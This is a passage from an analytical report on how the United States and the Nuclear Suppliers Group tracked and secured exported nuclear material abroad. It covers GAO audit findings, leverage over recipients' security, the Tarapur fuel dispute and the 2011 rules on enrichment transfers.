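DOE objected that the audit wrongly implied that nothing happened between formal visits. It said that staff from its laboratories also visited informally and worked with hosts on improvements. NRC officials added that US officials stationed in the host country sometimes confirmed the repairs. These are fair objections to using the 13 cases as a measure of neglect, but they do not help much with the problem of records, since neither DOE nor the other agencies had analysed whether they were meeting their own goals.

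DOE officials pointed instead to the record of thefts. They said nobody had stolen American nuclear material from a foreign facility since the 1970s, when thieves took two rods of low-enriched fuel. GAO replied that reported thefts are a poor guide when the government does not have good accounts of its material abroad. Someone at the site might still notice a theft, so the absence of reports is some evidence. But a site can have bad security for decades before anyone tries to rob it. Security at the facility that lost the two rods was still well below the IAEA's recommendations in 1990.

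### Finding the material

Officials needed to know where the material was before they could choose sites to visit. In 1992 Congress ordered the NRC to report within 90 days on the location and use of all HEU the United States had exported. The NRC delivered a report in January 1993 but said it could not reconcile American and foreign records in the time allowed.

GAO calculated from the supporting documents that the NRC had verified the location of 1,160 kg of HEU out of an estimated 17,500 kg, or less than 7%. American estimates matched the partner's figures in 22 cases and differed in six, and eight partners did not reply in time. Since more than half the cases matched but most of the HEU remained unverified, the partners holding the most were probably not among the matches.

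The other 16,340 kg was not necessarily missing. DOE officials later said more than 10,000 kg was in fuel from special-purpose reactors in Germany, France and Japan, where they considered it adequately protected. The NRC had expected a full reconciliation to take several more months, if Euratom agreed to take part. The agencies had not attempted one by the 2011 audit, 18 years later.

The main American database of nuclear material records what the United States exports and some transfers between other countries, but not what happens to the material afterwards. It has no regular information on how much U-235 a reactor has used up, how much plutonium the fuel now contains, or which building holds the fuel. Its managers told GAO that nobody should use it to estimate current stocks abroad.

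The United States had stronger legal rights to information about its partners' inventories than about their security. Nearly all its agreements require the partner, when asked, to report its stocks or let the IAEA report them. In 2011 the United States exchanged yearly figures with only five partners and did not systematically ask the others for theirs. One of the five gave figures for each facility. Japan's yearly report ran to 69 pages, while Euratom's had one page for all 27 of its member countries.

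Partners also need American approval for the places where they store HEU, separated plutonium or U-233. The NRC told GAO that the government approves all locations of Category I material before export. That approval does not show what is still at a location 20 years later, and DOE and NRC officials said there was no list of storage sites except those named in the agreement with one partner.

Australia tracked its exports more closely than the United States did. According to GAO, it supplied about 13% of the world's uranium each year, compared its records annually with those of every partner, and reported to its Parliament on where all Australian nuclear material was and what had become of it. Officials from several other leading exporting and importing countries said they had also arranged yearly comparisons with all their partners. The technology would have allowed the United States to do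 the same, but it chose to compare records with only five partners.

Australia also had an easier task. American officials said that if both countries reported on each facility, Australia would have to report on a few sites with American material, and the United States on hundreds with Australian material. A country that mostly sells uranium can agree to reciprocal reporting with little extra work. Australia's figures concern accounting rather than physical protection.

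### The agencies' objections

DOE, the NRC and the State Department disagreed with most of the audit's recommendations. In letters printed with the report, they defended the existing arrangements and gave reasons why an access right could do harm.

All three agencies said that IAEA safeguards helped to account for American material. The NRC argued, for example, that when spent power-reactor fuel is stored under safeguards, knowing exactly how much plutonium it contains is less important than knowing the exact amount of separated plutonium or HEU. This is a sensible way to set priorities. But GAO pointed out that the IAEA does not record which supplier's conditions apply to a particular batch and keeps countries' inventory figures confidential. Safeguards also could not replace the visits, because they do not cover physical protection.

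The State Department stressed that governments regard guarding nuclear material as their own sovereign responsibility. GAO accepted this but thought that partners might still grant access to the most sensitive sites, and cited the arrangement with India. That arrangement covers only consultation visits to two reprocessing plants, but it shows that a government protective of its sovereignty could agree to some access in advance.

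Reciprocity was a harder problem, because most cooperation agreements bind both sides equally. A partner that admitted American inspectors could ask to inspect its own material in the United States. The NRC warned that it might have to share sensitive details about American facilities with dozens of countries. GAO conceded that this concern had merit and added a warning about reciprocity to its recommendation. But the burden would differ greatly between partners, because some have very little material in the United States. An access right limited to HEU and separated plutonium would probably also expose fewer American sites than one covering all fuel.

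The State Department also expected American suppliers to lose business, because a country that could buy fuel elsewhere without accepting American inspections would have little reason to buy from the United States. The United States would then lose jobs, as well as influence over that country's nuclear programme. DOE said that security might get worse if countries refused to sign agreements at all. GAO replied that the State Department had given no further evidence of the commercial cost. The concern is still plausible, because the Nuclear Suppliers Group's guidelines do not call for other exporters to demand access.

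Neither GAO nor the two agencies, DOE and the NRC, had worked out what a full inventory would cost. The agencies said it would need more staff, more money and changes to the database. GAO, which had done no cost-benefit analysis, replied that the database's managers thought it could hold the information. Changing the software would probably cost less than negotiating with each partner and resolving differences between the records.

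DOE preferred to attach conditions to individual licences, which would leave the United States free to offer help and make follow-up visits. Licensing gives the United States bargaining power when a partner wants more material. GAO objected that cooperation agreements often last 30 years, and that a partner that needs no new shipment has less reason to admit a US team.

The State Department said that partners had let American teams into every site they had asked to see, in which case a formal right of access might add little. But the claim covers only the sites that officials requested, and they had not visited many of those believed to hold Category I material. GAO had also seen records of problems with access in high-income countries. A formal right would have mattered when a host refused a visit, though it would not have made the agencies request more visits.

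### What changed after 2011

In June 2013, two years after calling comprehensive accounting impractical, DOE completed an initial inventory of American HEU still abroad, which came to more than 13,000 kg. DOE had also planned to account for all civilian plutonium by the end of 2016, but in June 2017 its officials told GAO that work on American plutonium had begun and would take several more years.

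In September 2012, the agencies also agreed on a method for choosing sites, which scores possible visits on four criteria. The 2015 audit found better results. Teams made 53 assessments from April 2009 to March 2015. GAO counted 43 sites, but its breakdown adds up to 45, of which 32 met the IAEA's recommendations at the initial visit and 13 did not. The pass rate was therefore 71% if there were 45 sites, or 74% if there were 43.

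Security had probably improved, but the two audits are not directly comparable. The earlier one counted visits, including return visits to weak sites, while the later one counted sites by their first result. The periods they covered also overlap by 21 months. Even in the later period, about a quarter of the Category I sites (six of 23) fell short.

The United States had also come closer to meeting the five-year goal. By 2015 only seven countries held Category I quantities of American HEU, partly because the United States had removed material from others. Teams had visited all seven since March 2010. But the goal applies to countries, so a visit to one reactor satisfies it even if no team visits a storage site elsewhere in the country.

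GAO identified 11 sites with American HEU, four in Category I and seven in Category II, that no interagency team had visited for at least 20 years. Together they held 3,588 kg of HEU (2,261 kg unirradiated and 1,327 kg irradiated), about a quarter of all the American HEU in the 2013 inventory. The sites may have been well protected, but if teams had ever visited them, it was before the September 11 attacks and two revisions of the IAEA's recommendations.

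Some of the gaps were due to refusals. According to the 2015 audit, some countries had denied American officials access to sites, and limited access in major allied and other countries had hampered the work. The details are classified. The refusals are hard to reconcile with the State Department's 2011 statement, unless they came later or officials did not count the refused requests as formal ones. DOE said political circumstances had sometimes delayed or prevented visits. GAO replied that it was not clear whether DOE had asked to visit all the neglected sites.

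DOE agreed with GAO's 2015 recommendation to seek visits to these 11 sites but said it had already done enough for the recommendation to be closed. GAO disagreed. GAO's website now lists the recommendation as implemented, but the explanation there largely repeats the one for an earlier recommendation and cites nothing after July 2015, two months before GAO's report came out. It does not mention the 11 sites, so it is not evidence that anyone has visited them since.

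The seven recommendations from 2011 had mixed results, as GAO recorded them:

| Recommendation | Recorded result |
|---|---|
| Make a baseline inventory of weapon-usable material and set up yearly comparisons by facility | Implemented, on the basis of the HEU inventory and the start of work on plutonium |
| Get facility-level reports from partners that already exchange yearly figures | Not implemented |
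| Visit Category I sites that teams had not seen | Implemented, as far as access allowed |
| Seek access rights in new and renewed agreements | Not implemented |
| Set up a central database of American material abroad | Not implemented |
| Agree on goals and a process for choosing sites | Implemented |
| Review progress on the five-year goal and return visits | Implemented |

"Implemented" overstates what was done about the first of these, because the agencies had not set up yearly comparisons by facility. The changes that did happen were mostly ones that American officials could make without the partner's agreement, which an access right or a facility-level report requires.

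In August 2015 State Department officials told GAO that they had not acted on access rights because they did not believe partners would accept them. They may have been right, but they had not followed GAO's recommendation, which would have tested that belief. The agreements that came into force after the audit contained no such right. GAO had suggested that Congress could require one by law if the State Department did not seek it, but Congress had not acted by September 2016. In July 2026 the Code of Federal Regulations still listed country visits as a source of information for licensing decisions, but did not require recipients to allow them.

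## What suppliers did when a recipient's security fell short

An American team that found broken alarms or missing guards at a foreign reactor could not order the host country to fix the problem. American officials could hold back the next shipment, offer advice or money, or try to take the material back. They could also impose formal sanctions, but these were meant mainly for countries that tested bombs or evaded inspectors.

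### Leverage before delivery

A supplier has the most leverage before the goods leave. In *Physical Security Assurances for U.S. Nuclear Exports*, Shea (1978) sent the NRC's commissioners a draft State Department cable to American embassies. According to the draft, the United States had for several years reviewed a recipient's security, including by sending a team to the country, before exporting any Category I material. Embassies were to mention that a written promise of adequate protection would speed up licence reviews.

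A case from earlier that year shows how much a supplier could achieve while a licence was pending. In June 1976 the American company Westinghouse applied to export fuel rods containing 51 kg of plutonium for Beznau I, a Swiss power reactor. A factory at Dessel in Belgium would first make the rods into four fuel assemblies. An American review team had not been to Dessel. At Mol, a nearby site with the BR-2 research reactor, Belgium had begun to improve security but had not finished, according to an NRC paper of January 1978.

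On 24 January 1978 Washington asked its embassy in Brussels to get an official assurance that security at Dessel was equivalent to the measures in place or being installed at Mol. The request covered six points:

- guards on the site
- timely help from forces outside
- backup communications with those forces
- alarms inside the buildings
- control over who entered
- physical barriers

The fuel had to be ready to leave by 3 February, or Beznau would miss its next loading, delaying the research by at least a year. A Belgian foreign ministry official replied in a letter dated 26 January that Dessel met the normal requirements on all six points. The embassy relayed this the next day. *Approval of Urgent License to Export Mixed Oxide Fuel to Switzerland* (Shea, 1978) then recommended that the NRC issue the licence immediately.

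Because the licence was pending, Belgium answered in three days, but only with a promise. It offered to supply details later if the Americans wanted them, and the NRC staff made their recommendation without waiting for any. The deadline also put pressure on the NRC. The Swiss ambassador had written to its chairman about the urgency, and American officials expected the Swiss to consider a refusal "grossly inequitable", because the plutonium had entered the United States on the understanding that it would leave again.

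A supplier that delays shipments too often may lose its reputation for reliability. In the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Act of 1978, Congress made it U.S. policy to confirm the country's reliability as a supplier by promptly processing export licences for countries with effective non-proliferation policies.

In later decades American officials used export licensing to gain access to foreign sites. GAO found two cases since 2000 in which a team visited the site after a partner applied for American highly enriched uranium. It also found that teams visited two sites before the United States decided on licences for low-enriched fuel, and one site where much more American plutonium was expected. These visits mattered because the agreements gave American officials no right of access, though a visit does not by itself improve security.

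U.S. law also requires the Secretary of Defense to describe the security upgrades needed if the Secretary sees a genuine terrorist threat to an export of more than 2 kg of plutonium or 5 kg of highly enriched uranium. Officials can then ask for those upgrades before the material leaves the United States.

### Why leverage falls after delivery

Once the recipient has the fuel, the supplier can still complain, but it can only threaten to withhold something the recipient will need later.

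In July 1978, the NRC's commissioners wanted other governments to promise in writing that they would protect the Category I material they already had, as well as future deliveries. The State Department objected, as Shea reported, arguing that the new law did not require such a promise and that recipients were sensitive to growing American demands. Pressing for it could also make it harder to get assurances about future exports. As a compromise, the NRC staff proposed that embassies ask for a written promise about future material and an oral confirmation about the rest. The United States had less to bargain with over the older material, even though it was just as useful to a thief.

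A supplier regains leverage when the recipient needs more fuel. Power reactors typically refuel every one to two years, and each new licence gives the supplier another chance to ask about security. If one licence covers many years of fuel, the supplier has fewer of those chances.

In February 2017 the NRC approved the export of 144 kg of HEU for a Belgian reactor, but for a shorter period than requested, according to *Trump Era Dawns with Largest Bomb-Grade Uranium Export in Five Years* (2017), a press release from the Nuclear Proliferation Prevention Project at the University of Texas. The release credits the project's own petition for the change. Whatever the NRC's reason, a shorter licence means the recipient needs new approval sooner.

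This kind of leverage doesn't work on a recipient that needs nothing more from the supplier. A closed research reactor may still have HEU in its storage pond, but its owner will never apply for another fuel licence. A recipient may also find another supplier, as India did for its power station at Tarapur. The United States has had fewer opportunities to use HEU licences as leverage as fewer research reactors depend on American HEU. Applications for low-enriched fuel were rising by 2011, so some leverage remained, but over countries that were buying material that was less dangerous.

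### The plutonium shipment from France to Japan

A supplier can also keep some leverage after delivery by reserving a say over what happens to the material. The United States did this with plutonium from the spent fuel of Japanese reactors. The fuel had come from the United States, so American conditions still applied after a French plant extracted the plutonium.

The United States approved a first sea shipment in 1984. American, French and Japanese warships escorted it on a six-week voyage. A later Pentagon report, quoted in the Los Angeles Times' *U.S. May OK Shipping Plutonium by Sea*, cited significant logistical problems and an adverse effect on military readiness. In negotiations over future shipments, the Pentagon wanted either the United States to approve the security arrangements for each one or Japan to certify them.

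In 1988 the United States and Japan concluded a new nuclear cooperation agreement that gave Japan advance approval to reprocess American-supplied fuel, which had previously required consent case by case. The Wisconsin Project's testimony to Congress, *Proposed Nuclear Trade Agreement with Japan*, warned that this would make Japan less dependent on the United States. But according to GAO, Japan still had to send the United States a plan for transporting plutonium that covered the travel arrangements, the threat, the security risks and what to do in an emergency.

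The *Akatsuki Maru* left Cherbourg on 7 November 1992 with 1.7 tons of plutonium oxide. The oxide contained roughly 1.5 tons of plutonium, several hundred times the 2 kg at which Category I begins. The ship sailed around the Cape of Good Hope and through the Tasman Sea, and reached Tokai in January 1993. Ito's *Sea Transport of Plutonium by the Akatsuki Maru* gives the distance as 30,000 km without a stop. An armed vessel from Japan's Maritime Safety Agency escorted the ship. More than a dozen countries protested, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Plutonium-Laden Freighter Arrives in Japan*.

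A Japanese foreign ministry official told the Los Angeles Times (1992) that Washington had given "the green light" because it was satisfied with Japan's security measures. He denied reports that the Americans had at first insisted on more sophisticated anti-missile equipment for the escort. If those reports were right, the United States bargained over the equipment on a particular ship, a level of detail far beyond anything in paragraph 3 of the Nuclear Suppliers Group's guidelines. The official had reason to play down a dispute, but even by his account the United States gave its approval before the shipment went ahead. It is less clear whether the 1988 agreement gave Washington a formal veto over the plan.

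The arrangement worked partly because the plutonium was still in France. Japan needed it for Monju, its new breeder reactor, and could not easily get that much elsewhere. American officials could also study the transport plan before the ship sailed. The plutonium would need protection for years after it reached Japan. The transport plan did not help with that, so the officials still had to rely on Japan's assurances and on visits that Japan permitted.

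### Advice, fences and sensors

When a site with American material failed to meet the IAEA's recommendations, the US government first encouraged the host country to improve the site's security. It expected high-income countries to pay for the work themselves. For other countries, DOE could provide experts and money.

At one site with Category I material, a team recommended perimeter fences with sensors between them, cameras to check the alarms, and vehicle barriers. DOE officials told GAO that the country had made these improvements. But when GAO's auditors visited, the host government said it had carried out only part of its new security plan. The auditors saw an armed guard and a 12-foot fence still under construction. The advice had an effect, but the work was less complete than DOE had said.

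DOE also had a programme to improve security at 22 research reactors in 16 countries. By August 2009 it had finished upgrades at 18 of them for about $8 million, or less than $450,000 each. The upgrades included reinforced vaults, motion detectors, steel doors and fortified alarm stations. The United States paid for them because a theft anywhere could threaten it. Some of the reactors used Soviet or Russian fuel, so the programme did more than enforce American supply conditions.

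Equipment did not solve all the problems. In 2009 GAO reported on visits to five reactors, four with completed upgrades and one where work was continuing. At four of the five, the auditors found weaknesses such as these:

- At two reactors, the guards had held no emergency exercises with the outside forces that were supposed to help them. One of the two had no formal plan for an attempted theft.
- Staff at one reactor did not search visitors before letting them into restricted areas.
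- One site had heavy covers for the pools that held its HEU but was not using them. A thief would have needed a crane to move them.
- At another reactor, people could enter areas with nuclear material without a background check. The country also had no law to ensure that its nuclear facilities operated safely and securely.

Most of these problems concerned how people worked, but DOE's programme concentrated on equipment. A motion detector has limited use if nobody has practised what to do when it goes off. The five reactors were not a random sample, but they show that a site can have new American equipment and still fall short of the IAEA's recommendations.

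DOE also needed the host government's consent to help. One government took two years to decide whether to accept American money, then delayed approving the design and letting contractors in. The project ran up to four years late, and some weaknesses DOE had identified as early as 2002 were still there in 2009. Another government refused repeated offers of help for nine years, and the problem ended only when the country's last HEU was removed.

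Two other governments used their poor security as leverage, refusing help to improve it until the United States reached agreements with them on other nuclear matters. One held out until the United States ratified an agreement to supply civil nuclear technology and material. By the time the disputes were settled, DOE thought the terrorist threat near the two reactors was too serious to wait for new security systems, so it planned to remove the HEU instead.

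### Removing the material and converting reactors

Removing HEU takes away the need to guard it, and converting a reactor to low-enriched fuel means it won't need more HEU. In a February letter, the State Department (1978) told the NRC that the United States would honour its existing commitments to supply HEU, but would also try to reduce stocks abroad and encourage conversion where this was technically and economically feasible.

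Converting reactors to low-enriched fuel partly undid the effects of earlier exports. The first research reactors the United States supplied under its Atoms for Peace programme used low-enriched fuel. Many later switched to HEU, which lasted longer, cost less over time and gave scientists conditions that the low-enriched fuels of the day could not. Engineers then had to develop better low-enriched fuels so that reactors could switch back.

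By 2011 DOE had brought back more than 1,240 kg of American HEU from 23 countries and Taiwan, about 7% of the 17,500 kg it estimated the United States had exported. By December 2010 it had also helped convert 52 reactors that had used American HEU, or confirmed that they had closed. About 12,400 kg of the exported HEU was not eligible for return, because the United States had no approved way to handle some types of fuel, and other material was still in use or, in DOE's view, well enough protected.

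In April 2009 President Obama announced a plan to secure vulnerable nuclear material worldwide within four years. The table gives the results to December 2013, based on GAO's comparison of DOE's work with its goals. These totals aren't limited to American material.

| Activity | Goal | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Removing or disposing of HEU or plutonium | 1,201 kg | More than 1,600 kg |
| Diluting HEU to lower enrichment | 2,700 kg | About 4,900 kg |
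| Improving physical protection | 43 buildings | 32 buildings |
| Converting foreign reactors to low-enriched fuel | 34 reactors | 23 reactors |

DOE blamed the missed goals on political problems, including access to key sites, and on technical problems, such as delays in developing fuel for high-performance reactors. It then aimed to remove or dispose of another 1,029 kg by December 2019 and to convert 27 more facilities by the end of fiscal year 2019.

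Removing HEU was a more lasting solution than upgrading its protection, because the material no longer had to be guarded at the site. Removal still required the consent of the host government, which could refuse if it needed the fuel. A government may find removal easier to accept than foreign help at its reactor, as did the country that had rejected upgrades for nine years.

### Sanctions

As of 2011, the United States had never used its right to demand material back, and poor security would not have been grounds for doing so. Even a valid demand would depend on the other government's cooperation, because American officials cannot enter a foreign reactor and take the fuel.

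Paragraph 17 of the Nuclear Suppliers Group's guidelines, which deals with breaches, is wider because it covers understandings that include an agreed level of physical protection. Under the 2013 text circulated by the IAEA, suppliers should also avoid undermining one another's measures while they consult about a suspected violation.

The paragraph's stronger provisions depend on reports or findings by the IAEA. If the agency reports a serious breach of safeguards, suppliers should consider suspending exports while it investigates. Suppliers hold an extraordinary meeting if the IAEA's Board of Governors finds that a country has not complied with safeguards, or that the agency cannot verify the country's nuclear material.

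No comparable procedure exists for poor guarding, probably because the IAEA does not inspect physical protection as part of safeguards. A supplier would have to persuade other suppliers with its own evidence, most likely from a visit the recipient had allowed. If it then used that evidence to cut off supplies, other governments could become less willing to admit visitors.

We found no confirmed case of a supplier refusing or cancelling a delivery because the recipient's physical protection was inadequate. The United States reportedly held up export licences in 1975 for this reason, but we found no document confirming it. The closest confirmed case is Dessel, where the NRC staff waited for Belgium's assurances before recommending the licence. In August 2017 the NRC licensed only 3.7 kg of the 7.2 kg of HEU requested for a Belgian producer of medical isotopes, after 30 nuclear security experts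 objected. NPPP's *NRC Halves Export of Bomb-Grade Uranium for Belgian Medical Isotopes* (2017) does not show that physical protection was the reason for the reduction.

Licensing files are often confidential, so there may have been refusals that never became public. A recipient might also improve its security, or withdraw its application, before the supplier had to refuse. But American teams found inadequate security on 21 visits between 1994 and 2010, and the responses GAO described were advice, upgrades and removal of nuclear material.

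## Safety standards in nuclear supply: the Tarapur fuel and the 2011 enrichment rules

A country can guard a reactor well and still run it dangerously, but the Nuclear Suppliers Group's general guidelines cover only the guarding. They don't require a supplier of a power reactor to ask whether the buyer has a competent safety regulator, trained operators or a plan for an accident.

The 2013 text that the IAEA circulated mentions safety in a few places. In paragraph 15, for example, suppliers "recognize the importance" of including safety features when companies design and build plants on the trigger list. That sentence concerns designers and builders and sets no condition on exports.

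Safety matters more in paragraph 4(b), where it is a reason to supply. In 1992 the group agreed to export to non-nuclear-weapon states only if they accept full-scope safeguards, which cover all their nuclear material. According to NTI, the members added an exception when they wrote this rule into the guidelines in 1993. A supplier may export to a country without full-scope safeguards in "exceptional cases", if the goods are "deemed essential for the safe operation of existing facilities" and those facilities are under safeguards. The supplier should inform the other members and, "if appropriate", consult them.

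The exception makes sense for something like a replacement part for a cooling system, because refusing the part would endanger people near the reactor and do little to slow a weapons programme. But the paragraph has no test for what is "essential", and the group takes no collective decisions on licences, so the exporting government decides whether its own export qualifies.

### Russia's fuel for Tarapur

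Tarapur, on India's west coast, has two American-built reactors that run on low-enriched uranium. According to a 2006 article in the Indian magazine Frontline, the United States agreed in 1963 to supply them for 30 years, delayed shipments after India's 1974 nuclear test, and stopped them in 1980. France supplied the fuel from 1983 to 1993, and China reportedly sent 30 tonnes in 1994–95. China, then outside the Nuclear Suppliers Group, suspended its supplies after India's nuclear tests of May 1998, according to Disarmament Diplomacy's *India Tests Ballistic Missile, Receives Uranium from Russia* (2001).

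Russia had begun to prepare for such exports by May 2000, when President Putin amended a 1992 decree to set conditions for nuclear exports to countries without full-scope safeguards (Rice 2000, *Russia Reaffirms Nuclear Suppliers Group Commitment*). On 16 August Russia agreed to supply fuel for Tarapur's "safe operation". An American official told Wagner (2000, *Russia, India Sign Secret Nuclear Energy Accord*) that the deal "does not come close" to meeting the exception.

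The reactors had been under IAEA safeguards since 1994, according to the Arms Control Association's *Russia Ships Nuclear Fuel to India*, so the dispute was only about whether the fuel was essential for safety. Reeker (2001), the State Department's deputy spokesman, said in *U.S. Deeply Regrets Russian Shipment of Uranium Fuel to India* that at a December 2000 meeting the "overwhelming majority" of the group's 39 members expressed strong concern about the planned shipment. Members also protested directly to Moscow. Russia shipped the fuel anyway, and on 16 February 2001 the United States called the shipment a violation and urged Russia to cancel the arrangement.

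A diplomat from a Western member gave the main answer to Russia's argument: "If the reactors are unsafe, then they shouldn't operate." A shut-down reactor still needs cooling, but not fresh fuel. Old fuel becomes more dangerous if the operator leaves it in the core too long in order to keep producing electricity, so the hazard depended on India's decision to keep running the plant.

Russia could have replied that its partners could not make India shut the reactors down, and that if India was going to run them anyway, fresh fuel would make them safer. But any country could use this argument to get round the safeguards rule by refusing to close an ageing plant. Russian diplomats apparently also argued that India's 1998 tests had made it a nuclear-weapon state in practice, so looser controls should apply. That argument had nothing to do with safety, which suggests that Russia also had other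 reasons for wanting the trade.

India may really have been short of fuel in 2000. Russia's first consignment was 50 tonnes. Sources in the company that runs Tarapur expected it to last from 2001 to 2008, which works out to about 7 tonnes a year. At that rate, China's 30 tonnes would have lasted about four years. But a shipment expected to fuel two reactors for seven years looks more like ordinary supply than an emergency measure.

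The safety case was weaker when Russia announced a second 50 tonnes on 14 March 2006. Sergei Novikov, spokesman for the Russian nuclear agency Rosatom, said India had to replace the fuel to avoid "serious safety risks" from over-burning the old fuel. Rediff reported that India's foreign ministry also cited the safety exception and spoke of an "urgent" need. But Frontline called the safety claim a red herring, and by the operating company's own estimate, the reactors had enough fuel for another two years. They had also just returned to service after four and a half months of renovation and safety work, and India's nuclear regulator had cleared them to run for five more years.

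A senior American official quoted in *Russia ignores U.S., delivers nuclear fuel to India* saw "no immediate safety concern", though he thought there could be one within a year or two. The United States had asked Russia to wait until the group changed its rules. The fuel was in India by late April, and Washington asked the Indian government not to use it yet, as Dawn's *Russia rejects US plea to delay supply* reported. The official called the delivery an "irritant" that had "not been a major issue".

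In 2001 the United States accused Russia of breaking its commitments by supplying fuel for Tarapur. By 2006 the United States was negotiating its own nuclear deal with India and could hardly object as strongly. In September 2008 the Nuclear Suppliers Group exempted India from the requirement for full-scope safeguards, so Russia no longer needed a safety argument to supply the fuel.

Frontline reported that the group's objections had kept Russia from resuming supplies after the first consignment, which meant a gap of about five years. But the members never settled how to test a safety claim, and Russia used the same claim twice.

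### How the enrichment criteria came about

The Nuclear Suppliers Group has made safety a condition for exporting enrichment and reprocessing plants and their equipment and technology. Under its guidelines from 1978, suppliers had only to "exercise restraint" over these exports and meet a few special conditions. In February 2004, after investigators exposed the Pakistani scientist A.Q. Khan's smuggling network, President Bush called on the group to stop selling such technology to any country that did not already have a full-scale working plant.

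*Limiting Transfers of Enrichment and Reprocessing Technology*, by a former State Department negotiator of nuclear agreements, reports that most other members rejected a ban (McGoldrick, 2011). France proposed instead that a country could buy the technology if it met every criterion on a list. The list already included physical protection and safety, alongside NPT membership and compliance with safeguards.

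The United States held out for a ban until the spring of 2008. It then accepted the criteria but asked for more, including a "black box" rule. Under this rule the recipient can run an enrichment plant but doesn't get the knowledge to copy it. By November 2008 the members had a draft, which they called the "clean text", but agreement took until June 2011. The main disputes, as McGoldrick and Hibbs (2011), in *New Global Rules for Sensitive Nuclear Trade*, describe them, were these:

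| Government | Objection | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Argentina and Brazil | Recipients would need an Additional Protocol, which gives IAEA inspectors more information and access | The final text allows a regional inspection arrangement like theirs in the meantime |
| Canada | The black box would stop it from buying centrifuges and improving them | Partners may develop technology not proven on a significant scale by the end of 2008 without the black box, but the rule or an equivalent applies to transfers before they deploy a prototype |
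| South Korea | The United States wanted to bar countries that had renounced enrichment and reprocessing | The United States dropped the idea |
| Turkey | Suppliers would have to judge a region's stability and a recipient's reasons for wanting the technology | The members removed these criteria but let suppliers consider "any relevant factors" |
| South Africa | Suppliers should require nothing beyond the NPT | South Africa agreed at the June 2011 meeting, after the members had moved the Additional Protocol to a separate paragraph |

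None of these governments seems to have objected to the safety or physical protection criteria in particular. South Africa's position would have excluded both sets of criteria, but its reported complaint was about the Additional Protocol. Turkey and the Netherlands were willing to accept criteria that a country could meet through its own actions, such as joining a treaty. Most members had probably already made the safety and security commitments, so these criteria threatened their plans much less than the black box did.

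### What the recipient must commit to

The IAEA's *Communication Received from the Permanent Mission of the Netherlands* (2011) contains the rules the group adopted. Under paragraph 6(a), suppliers should not authorise a transfer unless the recipient meets all six criteria. The fifth is that the recipient has promised the supplier to meet agreed physical protection standards in line with current international guidance. Paragraph 3 already calls for an agreement on levels of protection, but paragraph 6(a) makes the export depend on the recipient's promise.

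The safety criterion, 6(a)(vi), is looser. It doesn't list the "accepted international safety conventions" to which the recipient must adhere, or specify whether the required commitment to IAEA safety standards must be a law, a treaty or a letter. It also doesn't require the recipient to make this commitment to the supplier, so a general declaration to the IAEA might be enough. The White House's *Statement by the Press Secretary on New Rules on Sensitive Nuclear Trade* (2011) welcomed criteria that limited transfers to nations that "meet agreed standards", including standards for safety. This overstated the safety requirement, since a country can commit to a standard and then fail to meet it.

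Paragraph 7(f), which applies only to enrichment, comes closer to a test of performance. Suppliers should "satisfy themselves" that the recipient has security arrangements "in place" that are equivalent or superior to their own. A supplier therefore has to look at the recipient's actual arrangements as well as its promises. The standard also varies between suppliers, because each compares the recipient's arrangements with its own.

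The purpose of 7(f) is to protect the plant and its technology from use or transfer that breaks the recipient's own laws, such as a corrupt engineer selling centrifuge drawings. The supplier's own security may be a poor benchmark for this. As Hibbs notes, the Khan network sold technology that Pakistan had stolen in the 1970s from enrichment programmes in the Netherlands and Germany. Both of those countries are now members of the group.

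The black box rule can also make a plant harder to regulate for safety, because a regulator needs to know how equipment can fail but the supplier wants to keep the design secret. Paragraph 7(b) therefore calls for suppliers to share what is necessary for regulation and safe operation "without divulging enabling technology". In the United States, the NRC reviews such plants, and American citizens employed by Urenco, the European enrichment company, have access to design knowledge. McGoldrick doubts this arrangement would suit every other country.

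### Checks and actual transfers

The criteria for safeguards rely on findings by the IAEA. For example, a country fails if a report by the agency's staff, under consideration by its Board of Governors, identifies a serious breach. The criteria for physical protection and safety have no equivalent, and neither paragraph 6 nor paragraph 7 provides for inspections or reports on them after delivery. Suppliers should consult the other members about a transfer's "non-proliferation related terms and conditions" before it begins, but they have no such duty to discuss the safety terms.

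A supplier can still add its own conditions and weigh any factor it considers relevant, which could include a bad accident record. According to Hibbs, this discretion is so wide that removing the criteria Turkey disliked made no practical difference.

There seems to be no public case of a supplier approving or refusing a transfer because of the safety or physical protection criteria. The group's chairman, Piet de Klerk, said in Arms Control Today's *The NSG in a Time of Change* that he did not expect "much immediate effect". Few countries wanted to buy the technology, and those that had it rarely sold it.

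McGoldrick lists six recent or planned transfers as of May 2011, all to countries that already had such technology. Five were for plants in the United States, France or China. The group's guidelines apply to exports to non-nuclear-weapon states, so the new criteria would not have covered these five. The sixth was reprocessing technology for Japan.

The other criteria would also exclude many difficult buyers before anyone considered safety. India would be excluded because it is outside the NPT. When the United States learned in 1995 that Russia's atomic energy minister had secretly agreed to provide Iran with a centrifuge plant, it pressed Russia to end its nuclear assistance to Iran because of the weapons risk. The safety criterion would decide a case only if a country had met every other condition, found a willing supplier and still refused to make a safety commitment. Refusing would be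 odd, since the commitment requires so little.

### Why reactor safety went to treaties and regulators

The Convention on Nuclear Safety is the main international safety agreement for power reactors, where an accident could do the most harm. It covers civilian plants on land. Governments adopted it in 1994, eight years after the Chernobyl accident, and it took effect in 1996. Each party must have safety laws and a regulator effectively separate from bodies that promote nuclear power. A party that cannot upgrade an unsafe plant should plan to close it as soon as practically possible, though the timing may take its energy needs into account. Every three years the parties submit national reports, question one another in writing and discuss the answers at a review meeting. The reviewers can criticise a country but cannot inspect its reactors or punish it, and the convention does not make nuclear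 supply depend on the result.

The convention does not cover enrichment or reprocessing plants, so a buyer of such a plant could join it to help satisfy criterion 6(a)(vi) without taking on any duty under it for that plant. Other conventions are broader. One adopted in 1986, for example, requires countries to notify others of an accident at a reactor or fuel plant if the radiation could cross a border and matter for another country's safety.

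One reason for leaving safety to national authorities, given in the convention's preamble, is that the state with jurisdiction over the plant is responsible for it. The parties also committed to general principles instead of detailed standards. A regulator on site can order repairs or stop a reactor the same day, while a foreign supplier may not have the right to enter the plant.

American regulators took a similar view before the convention existed. In 1980 the NRC approved the export of a Westinghouse reactor to the Philippines without assessing the risk to Filipinos living near the site. It reviewed health and safety effects only on American territory and on areas outside any country's jurisdiction, such as the high seas. A federal appeals court upheld the decision the following year.

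The suppliers also had a narrower purpose. In his 2011 letter to the IAEA, de Klerk wrote that the governments wanted to support economic development without contributing to nuclear weapons or terrorism, and he did not mention accidents. A reactor accident would also hurt the recipient first, which gives its government a reason to prevent one. That reason is weaker where much of the damage would fall on neighbouring countries, and a government short of electricity may accept a risk that its neighbours would not.

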